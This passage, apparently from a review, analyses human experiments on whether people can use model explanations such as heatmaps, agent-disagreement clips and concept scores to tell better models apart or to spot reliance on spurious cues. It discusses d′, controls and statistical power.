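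Leaving out the lapse rate, λ, can distort the result. If λ is set to zero and someone presses the wrong key on the 80-point pair, the fit treats that slip as a failure to see an enormous difference, which may flatten the whole curve. Prins and Kingdom fix λ at 0.02 in their example because such data usually contain too little information to estimate it. Very easy pairs can serve as attention checks. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*, included checks with obvious answers and excluded the 14 of 119 participants who failed them.

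Lee and colleagues used a same-or-different task to measure how well people distinguish simple marks that differ in properties such as length, luminance or color saturation. They set the threshold for each property at the difference that people called "different" 75% of the time. This threshold depends on the criterion, but how it changes with the property's value still matters for heatmaps. The saturation threshold grew in proportion to the saturation, while the luminance threshold barely changed until the marks were nearly white, then dropped sharply. Equal steps in attribution score may therefore not be equally visible, and a just-noticeable difference in reliance applies only to the color scale used to measure it.

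Researchers can use the same curves to test whether one kind of explanation works better than another, for example heatmaps or contour lines. They fit the answers for both kinds twice, once with a shared α and once with a separate α for each. A likelihood-ratio test then shows whether the separate values improve the fit by more than chance would explain. Prins and Kingdom stress that the two fits should differ only in this assumption, because otherwise a significant result could come from another difference between them.

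### How much silent degradation people notice

In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied a psychometric function to how people notice that an automated aid has become less reliable, a problem close to auditing. They reanalyzed an experiment in which 60 people worked with an aid that inspected smartphone screens for scratches. The aid was initially 75% or 90% reliable. After a training phase, its reliability stayed the same or dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. Participants checked its individual outputs and pressed a "Failure" button when they judged that it had got worse. Tan and colleagues describe no explanations of the aid's outputs, so the results show what people can notice from errors alone.

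The researchers estimated how large a drop would lead people to report a failure half the time, depending on how long they had been monitoring.

| Trials monitored | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop needed, aid initially 75% reliable | 18.2 | 10.1 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Drop needed, aid initially 90% reliable | 15.7 | 9.7 | 7.1 | 5.6 | 4.6 |

The values above 10 are extrapolations, because no participant experienced a drop larger than 10. The threshold is the point at which reports reach 50%, and it doesn't account for false alarms, so the later values may only appear to show that people were better at monitoring the less reliable aid. According to the fitted curves, a typical participant monitoring the 75% aid for 100 trials had a 31% chance of reporting a failure when nothing had changed, compared with 9% for the 90% aid.

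If these are taken as false-alarm rates, the curves' hit rates for a 5-point drop convert to a d′ of about 0.97 for the 75% aid (68% hits) and 1.50 for the 90% aid (55% hits). The conversion is rough because people could press the button at any time during the 100 trials, but it suggests that they were more sensitive to the decline of the more reliable aid and more reluctant to report it. The greater sensitivity makes sense because a 90% reliable aid makes fewer errors and their number fluctuates less, so a few extra errors stand out more. Tan and colleagues suggest that early reliability makes people more conservative about reporting. An experiment that adds explanations should include plenty of trials without any degradation, because otherwise a lower threshold could simply mean that the explanations made people more suspicious.

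### Controls

In a forced choice between two models, 50% may be the wrong baseline for people who have learned nothing from the explanations, as an experiment with random explanations shows. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, asked 796 people to compare models that predict the nightly price of Airbnb listings. In each of ten trials, a participant saw one listing, the two models' predictions and errors for it, and a bar chart for each model showing which features mattered most. The participant then chose the model that would be more accurate on new listings. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The final test used New York listings, so the New York model was the correct choice.

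One group saw bars of random length, which contained no information about either model, and chose correctly 54.8% of the time. The score was 49.5% in a version with 19 features and 60.2% in a version with eight more features. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people chose the model with the smaller displayed error, although the instructions warned them that this model would not always be better. They didn't test this explanation directly, but always choosing that model would give the correct answer for five of the ten listings in the first version and six in the second, very close to the observed scores.

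The apparent benefit of explanations depends heavily on the baseline. In the version of the experiment with more features, people who saw explanations from SHAP, a widely used attribution method, were right 69.5% of the time. That is 19.5 points above 50%, but only 9.3 points above the group with random bars. Even the 9.3-point gap may overstate the benefit, because each attribution method came with its own pair of models. The SHAP pair differed more in accuracy on the test listings (0.65 against 0.29) than the pair for ridge regression, a simple linear method (0.61 against 0.46), so the better model may have been easier to recognize from its predictions alone. A control group should see the same models, inputs and predictions as the main group and differ only in the explanation.

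In the fence experiment, the simplest precaution is to hide labels, predictions, confidence scores, file names and anything else that could identify a classifier. Overseers in a real audit would normally see the predictions, so a separate condition should show them alongside the heatmaps. Comparing this condition with one that has predictions but no heatmaps shows how much the heatmaps add. Random heatmaps in the same colors help to show whether any gain comes from the information in the maps or merely from having something to look at.

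Swapping the explanations is a stronger test. The researcher attaches each classifier's heatmaps to the other classifier and changes nothing else. If overseers chose correctly 70% of the time because of the heatmaps, they should now choose correctly about 30% of the time. If they still score 70%, they are relying on something else.

Pairs with no difference are just as important. When both sets of maps come from the same classifier, every "different" answer is a false alarm. In a forced choice, such pairs have no correct answer, but they show whether people favor one side. They are too easy in one respect, because even two copies of a classifier that differ only in their random seed, the number that sets their starting values and the order of their training images, will usually produce slightly different maps. An overseer can notice that difference without learning anything about the fence.

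As a baseline, Denain and Steinhardt trained 12 normal classifiers that differed only by seed and measured how far apart their explanations were. A method counted as detecting a faulty classifier only if the classifier's explanations were more unusual than those of all 12 normal ones. Integrated gradients, an attribution method, detected all four classifiers trained with printed class numbers, guided backpropagation detected two, and Grad-CAM detected one. The experiment had no human participants, so it does not show what overseers would notice, although its distance measure tends to agree with human judgments of similarity.

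Human experiments can use the same standard. Overseers should say "different" more often when one classifier relies on the fence than when two sound classifiers differ only by seed. In an odd-one-out task, the two sets of maps from sound classifiers should come from different seeds, since otherwise people can succeed by finding the two sets that match exactly. A detectable difference does not necessarily identify the fault. For the classifier trained with a number on every image, the integrated-gradients maps were unusual overall, but how unusual a map was did not predict whether its image carried the number (the area under the ROC curve was 0.42, where guessing gives 0.5).

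### How many people, pictures and models

Small differences take far more trials to detect than large ones. Distinguishing a true score of 60% from 50% with 80% power takes about 200 independent trials (with a two-sided test at the 5% level). Distinguishing 52% from 50% takes about 4,900, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of trials. If the baseline comes from a control group, it has its own sampling error, so these comparisons take about 390 and 9,800 trials per group, respectively.

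The required number of trials should also include some margin, because adding trials can reduce power. In an odd-one-out example from Christensen, 297 trials give 80.2% power, but 300 give only 77.4%. The number of correct answers needed for significance must be a whole number, so it rises in steps as trials are added, and power drops at each step. In this example, power stays above 80% only from 318 trials onward.

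To conclude that overseers can't tell two models apart, a researcher has to name a score that would matter and show that the true score is lower. A nonsignificant result isn't enough. In another of Christensen's examples, a researcher uses 100 matching trials to try to show that the true score is below 67%. The test succeeds 96% of the time if people are guessing, but only 38% of the time if their true score is 60%, even though 60% is also below the limit.

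All these calculations treat answers as independent, but answers from the same person tend to be alike. For example, some people look at the background throughout and others never do. Suppose 49 people each complete 100 trials, and the correlation between two answers from the same person is 0.05. The usual correction divides the total of 4,900 trials by 1 + (100 − 1) × 0.05, which leaves the equivalent of about 820 independent trials. If 490 people each completed ten trials instead, the equivalent would be about 3,400. Recruiting more people therefore helps more than giving each person more trials.

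Answers about the same picture also resemble one another, because the fence may be obvious in one heatmap and hidden behind the horse in another. In the Airbnb experiment, the listings varied more in difficulty than the participants did in ability. Dinu and colleagues used a mixed model, which estimates the two kinds of variation together:

probability correct = logit⁻¹(person's ability + item's easiness + effects of the conditions)

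The function logit⁻¹ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The statistical model estimates how much people and items vary, and includes that variation when calculating the uncertainty in the effects of the conditions. Ignoring this variation would make the effects look more certain than they are.

The low end of the researchers' estimate for the variation between items is a standard deviation of 0.59 on the logit scale. With only ten listings, choosing different ones would typically move the average score up or down by about 4.7 percentage points. The group with random explanations scored 4.8 points above 50%, so a different choice of listings might have produced no excess at all, even with thousands more participants.

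The mixed model has to reflect how the data were collected. Tan and colleagues checked at five points in each of 720 monitoring sessions whether the person had reported a failure yet, which gave 3,600 observations. Observations from the same session are related, since anyone who has reported a failure by trial 40 has also done so by trial 60. Their model allows for differences between people but has no term for the session, so their confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

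The analysis of the fence experiment needs terms for people, pictures and classifiers. If the researcher trains only one classifier at each level of reliance on the fence, a quirk of that classifier can look like an effect of the reliance, however many people and pictures the experiment includes. Training several classifiers with different seeds at each level lets the researcher estimate how much such quirks matter.

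Mixed-effects models can't correct for everything. Prins and Kingdom point out that a standard psychometric function assumes that each answer depends only on the display. This assumption fails if people avoid giving the same answer many times in a row or become careless toward the end. Random ordering, breaks and easy pairs spread throughout the session reduce these problems or at least reveal them. Feedback also needs care, because telling people after each trial whether they were right trains them to tell the models apart, and overseers in an audit seldom receive such training.

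## How often do people pick the right model from its explanations?

In a typical experiment, a participant sees explanations from two models that made the same predictions and picks the model likely to do better on new data. Because the predictions match, only the explanations can help. Scores range from about chance to 95%, and the gap in accuracy between the two models explains little of that variation. Scores seem to depend more on whether the worse model relies on something an ordinary person can recognize as wrong.

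### The early experiments

In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin asked people to choose between two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The posts contain header information and author names that predict the label but are useless on other texts. The researchers trained one classifier on the original posts and the other on a version with many of these features removed. The first classifier was more accurate on held-out posts from the same newsgroups (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages about religion (57.3% against 69.0%), so anyone who relied on the newsgroup test score would have deployed the worse model.

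The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, with 100 people in each condition. Each saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for a handful of posts, with at most six words highlighted per explanation, and then chose between the classifiers once. According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey paper, 89% chose correctly when an algorithm picked posts that covered the most influential words, and 75% when the posts were random. Guessing would give 50%. These scores convert to d′ values of 1.73 and 0.95.

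Those d′ values measure how well people could tell the models apart using up to six posts together. If six posts supplied independent evidence and people used all of it, d′ for a single post would be smaller by a factor of √6, or about 0.71 and 0.39, which corresponds to choosing correctly about 69% and 61% of the time.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compared two image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG-16, which scored 69.20% and 79.09% in mean average precision on the same set of photographs. For photographs that both networks had labeled correctly, 54 Mechanical Turk workers saw one visualization from each network and rated which was more reliable, on a scale from −2 (AlexNet clearly more reliable) to +2 (VGG-16 clearly more reliable). The average rating was 1.00 with guided backpropagation alone and 1.27 with guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM combined.

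These averages give only a minimum for the share of correct choices. For an average of 1.27, that share is lowest if everyone who was right answered +2 and everyone who was wrong answered −1. In that case 76% were right, a d′ of about 0.98. For guided backpropagation alone, the same reasoning gives at least 67% and a d′ of 0.61. Both figures split any "equally reliable" answers evenly between the networks. The experiment's main weakness is that it used only one pair of networks, and their architectures differ. A worker who simply liked the look of VGG-16's maps would have scored as well as one who understood them.

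Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) got much weaker results in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, which tested nine ways of highlighting text, two of them random. They trained a good and a bad classifier for each of two datasets. For Amazon product reviews, they stopped training the bad classifier after one pass through the data instead of eight. For scientific abstracts, they trained the bad classifier on one narrow topic per field, such as quantum physics for physics. The good classifier's F1, a score that combines precision and recall, was 0.09 higher on both datasets (0.90 against 0.81 for reviews and 0.94 against 0.85 for abstracts).

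Participants judged which classifier was more reasonable and could also state no preference. Across this task and two others, 367 Mechanical Turk workers worked with reviews, and 121 students and graduates in technical subjects worked with abstracts. A correct answer earned 1 point if the participant was confident and 0.5 if unsure, and a wrong answer lost the same amounts. On reviews, the best method averaged 0.07, not significantly better than the 0.02 for random highlights. On abstracts that both classifiers had labeled correctly, the best method averaged 0.24. On abstracts that both had labeled incorrectly, no method was clearly best.

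The scoring mixes accuracy with confidence, so these results can't be converted to an exact d′. If people were as confident when wrong as when right, a score of 0.07 corresponds to a d′ between about 0.1 and 0.25, and a score of 0.24 to a d′ between about 0.4 and 0.9. The figures for abstracts are also imprecise, because each average is based on only 50 answers.

One of the methods, which averaged −0.22 on the correctly labeled abstracts, may even have led people toward the worse classifier. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni noticed that when two explanations were about equally sensible, people preferred the one with more highlighted text. With this method, the better classifier usually relied on a few highly relevant phrases, so its explanations highlighted less text.

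### Why the gap in accuracy predicts so little

The better model scored about 12 points higher on accuracy in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment, 10 in Selvaraju and colleagues', and 9 in both of Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's. The experiments measured accuracy differently, but not differently enough to explain why people did well in the first two and close to chance on product reviews.

The newsgroup task was easy because the worse classifier relied on words that had nothing to do with religion. Participants could see without knowing any machine learning that an author's name is a poor reason to label a post "atheism". The undertrained review classifier probably had no flaw this obvious. A classifier that has learned too little can still respond to relevant words such as "great" and "broken" but give them the wrong weights, in which case its highlights look reasonable to a reader.

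Two experiments with a much larger gap support this. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023), 120 people chose among three image classifiers: Swin Transformer (84.1% accurate), VGG-16 (71.6%) and AlexNet (56.5%). They saw explanations for five images on which all three classifiers made the same prediction, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. The researchers deliberately picked images for which the better classifiers had more sensible explanation maps, such as one that covered a cat's head and body and ignored the background. Even so, people did much better with Grad-CAM than with LIME.

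In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the task with 60 new participants and four attribution methods. Before receiving any help, two groups of five people who saw LIME maps chose correctly 36% of the time, a d′ of about 0.09. This estimate is rough because the groups were so small, but the choice was clearly not easy for them, even with a gap of 27.6 points between the best and worst classifiers.

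Some of the difficulty came from not knowing how to read the maps. In the 2023 experiment, people who spent about 15 minutes asking an expert about an example explanation were better at choosing the right model afterwards than people who spent the same time reading. In the 2025 experiment, one of the LIME groups spent 15 minutes reading on their own, and their share of correct choices fell from 36% to 32%.

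### When prior beliefs cannot supply the answer

People can also choose the right model by checking whether its highlights match their own view of the problem. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) argue in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* that this inflated earlier results. Belief bias is the tendency to judge a statement by whether it fits one's prior beliefs instead of by its logical strength. For example, people reject the valid argument "all birds are animals, and no animals can fly, so no birds can fly" more often than the same argument about cats, because they know that birds fly. Time pressure strengthens the bias, which is a concern for studies that rely on online workers, who earn more per hour by working fast.

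González and colleagues used models that answer a question by selecting a span of text from a Wikipedia passage. The high-quality model was BERT-base, a standard language model, trained on a large set of such questions. The medium-quality model was a smaller version of BERT trained on the same questions, which scored about 20 F1 points lower. The researchers trained the low-quality model to find the last word of the question and select the first place it appears in the passage. They compared two attribution methods. Plain gradients measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in each word's representation. Integrated gradients add up these responses along a path from a blank input to the real one. For both methods, the display highlighted the ten highest-scoring words.

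In the first experiment, 123 people predicted which span of a passage a model would select as its answer. They saw the model's actual answer after each question, so they could learn how it behaved. Some passages contained an extra sentence designed to mislead models but not people. The table shows how often people's predictions matched the model's answer, excluding each person's first 15 questions.

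| Model and passages | No highlights | Plain gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality, ordinary passages | 45% | 79% | 84% |
| High-quality, misleading sentence added | 38% | 49% | 52% |
| Low-quality, ordinary passages | 16% | 69% | 58% |
| Low-quality, misleading sentence added | 12% | 72% | 63% |

Without highlights, people never worked out the low-quality model's rule. On ordinary passages, they gave the true answer 48% of the time and the model's answer only 16% of the time. Highlights helped a great deal. Integrated gradients worked better for the high-quality model, while plain gradients worked better for the low-quality model, where people's own answers were little use. Testing only the high-quality model, as most earlier studies had done, would have favored integrated gradients.

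These scores have no d′ because people could select any span, so there is no fixed chance level. The scores may overstate how well people understood the models. The highlighted words were those that most influenced where the model's selected span began and ended, so participants could sometimes find the answer from the highlighting without knowing why the model had chosen it.

In the second experiment, 48 people each looked at 30 questions with highlights from two models side by side, and picked the model they thought would perform better in general use.

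| Pair of models | Plain gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| High against low quality | 89% (d′ = 1.73) | 95% (d′ = 2.33) |
| High against medium quality | 85% (d′ = 1.47) | 52% (d′ = 0.07) |

On the easy pair, the two methods did not differ significantly. On the harder pair, people using integrated gradients were close to guessing, at 52%, while people using plain gradients did almost as well as they had on the easy pair. Each condition had about 360 answers, but from only about 12 people. If two answers from the same person correlate at 0.05, the 52% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the true d′ could be as high as 0.36, which is still far below 1.47.

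González and colleagues argue that belief bias was enough to solve the easy pair, because participants could answer the question themselves and choose the model that had highlighted the relevant words. When both models highlighted roughly plausible words, this shortcut stopped working and people had to think harder. But the drop occurred with only one of the two methods, so the displays must have played a part. Participants also described how the worse model would fail. On the harder pair, about half the comments from people using integrated gradients were complaints about irrelevant highlights, compared with about 15% for plain gradients. Nobody calculated how well an ideal observer would have done with either display, so it is unclear whether the integrated-gradients highlights lacked the necessary information or people could not use it. González and colleagues suggest that engineers might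 make better use of these highlights than online workers did.

Belief bias also affects what a high d′ means. Forced choice does not remove this bias, because the bias changes what people count as evidence. It raises d′ when the better model reasons as people do. If the better model instead relies on valid cues that people find strange, belief bias leads them to choose the worse model, and d′ can become negative. In all the pairs that González and colleagues tested, the better model reasoned as people do.

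### Maps designed to give away the answer

Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, tested how much attribution maps could help under ideal conditions. They trained two copies of an image classifier to detect buses and trains. One learned from correct labels, and the other from a dataset in which every picture labeled "bus or train" actually showed a car, van or truck, so it became a car detector.

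The researchers recruited 43 people with some machine learning experience and later excluded one. Each participant studied 32 practice images with both models' predictions and confidence levels. They then answered 12 questions about which model was more likely to classify a new image correctly and three about which model to deploy. Some saw no maps, some saw maps only during practice, and some saw them during both practice and the test. The maps came from Grad-CAM, from SmoothGrad (which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image) or from an "oracle".

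The oracle maps were artificial. If a model detected a bus or train, its map highlighted a vehicle, or a rectangular region if there was no vehicle. If it detected neither, the map highlighted some other object. When both models gave the same answer, the more confident one had the brighter map. The difference between the two maps therefore always indicated the correct choice.

| Maps | Shown in practice only | Shown in practice and test |
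|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% (d′ = 1.19) | 48.9% (d′ = −0.04) |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6% (d′ = 0.69) | 66.7% (d′ = 0.61) |
| Oracle | 72.2% (d′ = 0.83) | 75.6% (d′ = 0.98) |

People without maps scored 67.8%, a d′ of 0.65. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Im and colleagues found no significant difference between this group and any other. People who had SmoothGrad maps throughout differed most, scoring 19 points lower, but this difference narrowly missed significance. Maps also made no significant difference in a separate task, where people predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a model's answer.

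With the oracle maps, people scored 75.6%, while an ideal observer who knew the rules would have scored 100%. The maps therefore contained the necessary information, and people's errors came from how they read or used it. Their comments suggest that many never worked out the rules. One person who had seen oracle maps during practice concluded that the better model looks for "long horizontal smears".

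The result doesn't rule out that attribution maps can help. Im and colleagues treat the oracle as an approximate upper limit on the maps' benefit, but it is a limit only on the information a map can provide. A real map with less information could help more if people found it easier to read. The oracle was a code that nobody had explained to the participants, and a short lesson might have raised their scores considerably.

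The experiment also had only five to seven people in each group. The oracle group's lead of 7.8 points has a 95% confidence interval from about −5 to +21 points, so a large benefit remains possible. That interval is probably too narrow, because it assumes each person's 15 answers are independent.

One result suggests that the oracle maps taught people something. When asked how the models differed, 5 of the 12 people who had seen oracle maps mentioned that one model mistook cars for buses or trains, compared with 3 of the 24 who had seen the real maps and 1 of the 6 who had seen no maps. But noticing a fault did not reliably lead to better choices about individual images.

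### Comparing agents by where they disagree

Some researchers have run similar tests with agents, programs that choose a series of actions in a game or simulation. A heatmap of one decision reveals little about an agent's overall behavior, so researchers often show short clips of the agent at work instead. HIGHLIGHTS, an established method, summarizes each agent separately by selecting moments when, by the agent's estimates, its best action is much better than its second-best. If two competent agents have the same critical moments and handle them in the same way, their summaries look alike even if the agents behave differently elsewhere. The digit-reading networks with matching concept grids had the same problem.

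Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, developed a method that looks for disagreements instead. It runs one agent and checks at every step what the other would do. When their choices differ, it lets the second agent go its own way for a few steps, records what happens and then returns it to the point where they separated. It ranks each disagreement by how far apart the agents end up:

importance = |V(first agent's final state) − V(second agent's final state)|

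V is the sum of both agents' estimates of how good a state is, after each agent's estimates are rescaled to a common range. Five of the highest-ranked disagreements, chosen to avoid repetition, become clips that show both agents on screen together.

In one experiment, 74 people compared agents that played Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. The expert agent averaged 110,000 points, an agent that was worse at seeing approaching cars averaged 55,000, and one with half the expert's training averaged 50,000. Participants judged all three pairs, with a 50% chance of guessing each correctly. Those who saw disagreement clips did significantly better on every pair than those who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips, even when the agents' averages differed by only 5,000 points. The HIGHLIGHTS group often failed to recognize the expert. One clip of the expert showed the frog hopping back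 and forth between logs, which some participants took for indecision. Amitai and Amir give the success rates only in a bar chart, which is too imprecise for calculating d′.

In a second experiment, 45 people watched clips of agents driving on a highway and judged which of two agents showed more of a certain trait. For one pair, people did significantly better with disagreement clips than with HIGHLIGHTS clips, but mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of an agent trained to keep its distance from other cars happened to show it only in the bottom lane, where the other agent had been trained to drive. On one question about the other pair, people did worse with disagreement clips, though not significantly, because those clips happened to show one of the agents with no cars ahead of it.

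Showing people clips where two agents disagree can help more than showing each agent separately, but the evidence comes mainly from one game. The Frogger experiment also changed two things at once, because the disagreement clips showed more informative moments and showed both agents facing the same situation. A control group that watched both agents side by side at randomly chosen moments would separate these effects.

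The ranking formula may also explain why the method worked better in Frogger. It favors moments after which one agent is clearly better off, according to the two agents' combined estimates. This is useful for judging which agent scores higher, but less useful for judging how the agents' styles differ when they have different goals.

Such clips can also mislead an overseer about the size of a difference. Two agents that disagree once in a thousand steps could produce clips as dramatic as those from two agents that disagree constantly, so the clips would need to come with a count of how often the agents disagreed.

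### Matching a description to an agent

*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) tested whether written summaries work better than clips. A large language model summarized an agent's strategy from 50 episodes of its behavior, converted into text. The agents had to find a key and unlock a door in a simple grid world. An agent with a wide field of view succeeded in 93% of episodes, a short-sighted agent in 77%, and an agent that acted at random never succeeded.

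After exclusions, 192 people took part. Each received either written summaries or HIGHLIGHTS clips. For each summary, they watched three 20-second videos of different agents and picked the one it described, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. People did better than guessing with both formats. The difference between the formats was not significant for any of the three agents, and neither format did better for all three. With roughly 96 people per format, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more.

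When people saw both formats in a separate task, 75.5% nevertheless judged the written summary better for understanding the agent. Written summaries also made people significantly more confident, but not significantly more accurate, when identifying the short-sighted agent.

A person could match a summary to the random agent just by noticing that it wanders, so a correct match doesn't show that they can tell a good agent from a bad one.

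### No study reports both sensitivity and criterion

No published study appears to report both d′ and a criterion for people using explanations to tell two models apart. The closest is *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which uses both measures to study when language models decide to act. A hit is a model acting when it should, and a false alarm is a model acting when it shouldn't. The observers in that study are models, and they are not comparing other models.

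The d′ values for the choice experiments above are probably somewhat low because they come from percentages mostly pooled across people. They also aren't corrected for any tendency to choose one side of the screen. Ribeiro and colleagues, Selvaraju and colleagues, and González and colleagues all varied which model appeared on which side, so this tendency can't have favored the better model, though it may have lowered the scores.

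A more serious gap is that none of these experiments compared two equally good models, so none measured how often people prefer one model without good reason. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's results suggest this may happen often. Their participants had the option of stating no preference, but for most methods the scores on product reviews were spread evenly on both sides of zero. People who could not tell the classifiers apart often chose one anyway, and were wrong about as often as they were right.

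## Can people tell from explanations that a model relies on the wrong thing?

An overseer who must approve or reject a single model has no better model to compare it with, so they have to recognize from the explanations that the model relies on something it shouldn't. In experiments on this task, people who didn't know what to look for mostly failed, and warning them helped with only some kinds of explanation.

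Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested whether people can tell from attribution maps if a network relies on a picture or on the caption printed in it. They trained four networks to recognize zebras, cabs and cucumbers in photographs with one-word captions. For one network the caption always named the right object, and for the others random words replaced some or all of the correct captions. To find out what each network relied on, they tested its accuracy on photographs without captions.

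Fifty Mechanical Turk workers then judged either the network whose captions were always right or the one whose captions were always random. In each of six tasks, a worker saw four photographs with their maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. The workers identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 300 answers, the margin of error is at least 6 points, so their true score could have been at most a little higher.

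The 52% does not convert to a d′, because the result depends on how often the caption really mattered more. For cabs, every network relied more on the picture, so a worker who always favored the picture would have been right about cabs without looking at any map. But workers who judged the network with reliable captions rated the caption as more important for cabs.

Workers were also "very confident" about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The experiment used two attribution methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, and whenever one led workers to the right answer, the other did not.

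Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues proposed concept scores as an alternative. Their method, TCAV, finds the direction in a network's internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as "caption". The score is the share of a class's pictures for which a small step in that direction raises the network's output for that class. These scores closely matched the results of the caption-removal test. But the workers saw only attribution maps, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have done better with concept scores.

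### Quality testers who read the labels

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported some experience with machine learning. For each model, they saw photographs of four dog breeds with the predicted labels and attribution maps, then rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

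The four conditions were a sound model, a model trained on randomly assigned labels, a model whose last layer had lost its trained values, and a sound model labeling breeds it had never seen. Participants firmly rejected the models in the last three conditions. The reasons they gave show that they did so mainly because the models' labels were wrong, and they rarely cited the maps.

The fifth model relied on backgrounds. The researchers had given each breed its own background in the training photographs, such as a canyon for beagles and a blue sky for Chihuahuas, and used the same backgrounds in the test. The labels were therefore probably mostly correct, so participants had to rely on other evidence. Most said the maps did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, but they did not reject this model as decisively as the others, and some still recommended it.

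Adebayo and colleagues say participants were unsure about this model, but the average ratings suggest that two of the three attribution methods may have helped. With plain gradients, the average rating was 3.88 for the sound model and 2.35 for the one that relied on backgrounds. With SmoothGrad, the averages were 3.77 and 1.98. With integrated gradients, participants rated the faulty model slightly higher, at 3.05 compared with 2.81 for the sound one. The published averages don't include the spread needed to calculate d′.

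Even the two large drops are hard to attribute to the maps, because nobody judged the models without maps and the photographs also differed. Only the faulty model was shown with dogs pasted onto unusual backgrounds, and a pug on a highway could make a tester suspicious whatever the map shows. The researchers acknowledge that the reliance on labels may also be specific to this task, because far more people can check a dog's breed than a label on an X-ray.

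### Does it help to know that there may be a cue?

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a control group without explanations and warned half the participants about possible spurious cues. They first measured what the explanations contained, using X-rays of hands sorted by stage of growth, X-rays of knees sorted by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset, they added a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class as a cue.

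The researchers checked whether a model had learned the cue by adding the cue to images that the model had placed in other classes and counting how many it then moved to the cue's class. They called a model spurious if it moved more than 85% of the images, and normal if it moved fewer than 10% for every cue and class.

They then compared attribution maps using structural similarity, a score of how alike two images look that is 1 for identical images and near 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives three of their measures for the hand X-rays.

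| Measure | Maps compared | Desired score | Tag, plain gradients | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, plain gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known spurious signal detection | Spurious model's map of an image with the cue, and an ideal map that marks only the cue | High | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| Cause for concern | Spurious and normal models' maps of images without the cue | Low | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
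| False alarm | Spurious and normal models' maps of images with the cue | Low | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 |

The spurious model's maps marked the tag fairly well when it was in the image, but hardly marked the blur. The maps also tended to mark the tag when the model did not use it. For the dog photographs, the normal model's plain-gradient maps were slightly closer to the ideal tag-only map than the spurious model's (0.76 against 0.71). An overseer who flagged every model whose maps marked the tag would therefore catch the faulty ones but also raise many false alarms.

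The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. By the researchers' rule of thumb, 0.37 means weak similarity, so the two models' maps looked quite different even without the tag. But maps from two sound models can also differ, and none of the measures compares two sound models.

When the researchers tested for the spurious signals by name, concept scores revealed the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only for legitimate concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the scores of spurious and normal models did not differ significantly. The study also included influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on the model's output for a given picture. For a picture with the tag, the top-ranked images of a spurious model tend to have the tag too, but an overseer would see this only after choosing a picture with the tag.

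For the human experiment, the researchers recruited 200 people. Of these, 51 were machine learning researchers or practitioners, and 99 had little or no familiarity with the field. They rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale as in the 2020 study. These are the median ratings:

| Display | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
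|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that without a warning, no explanation led people to reject the spurious model, and that with a warning, only concept scores did. This fairly summarizes the decisions, but the median ratings suggest that the warning did not make people with concept scores more sensitive to the difference between the models. Their median rating was one point lower for the spurious model than for the normal one, with or without a warning. The warning lowered both medians by a point, as a stricter standard would, and this turned a neutral rating of the spurious model into a rejection.

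People with SmoothGrad maps also rated the spurious model one point below the normal one, and the warning changed neither rating. Among people who saw only predictions, the warning lowered the normal model's rating and did not change the spurious model's. The warning seems to have made these people more suspicious of sound models without helping them find the faulty one. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, and calculating d′ and a criterion would require the share of people in each group who gave each rating.

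### Information that people may not be able to use

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the explanations in such tests contain more information than Adebayo and colleagues' measures suggest. They showed that the measures can't identify a useless explanation. In a test with artificial heatmaps, an ideal map scored 1.000 for known-signal detection, and a map of pure noise scored 0.965.

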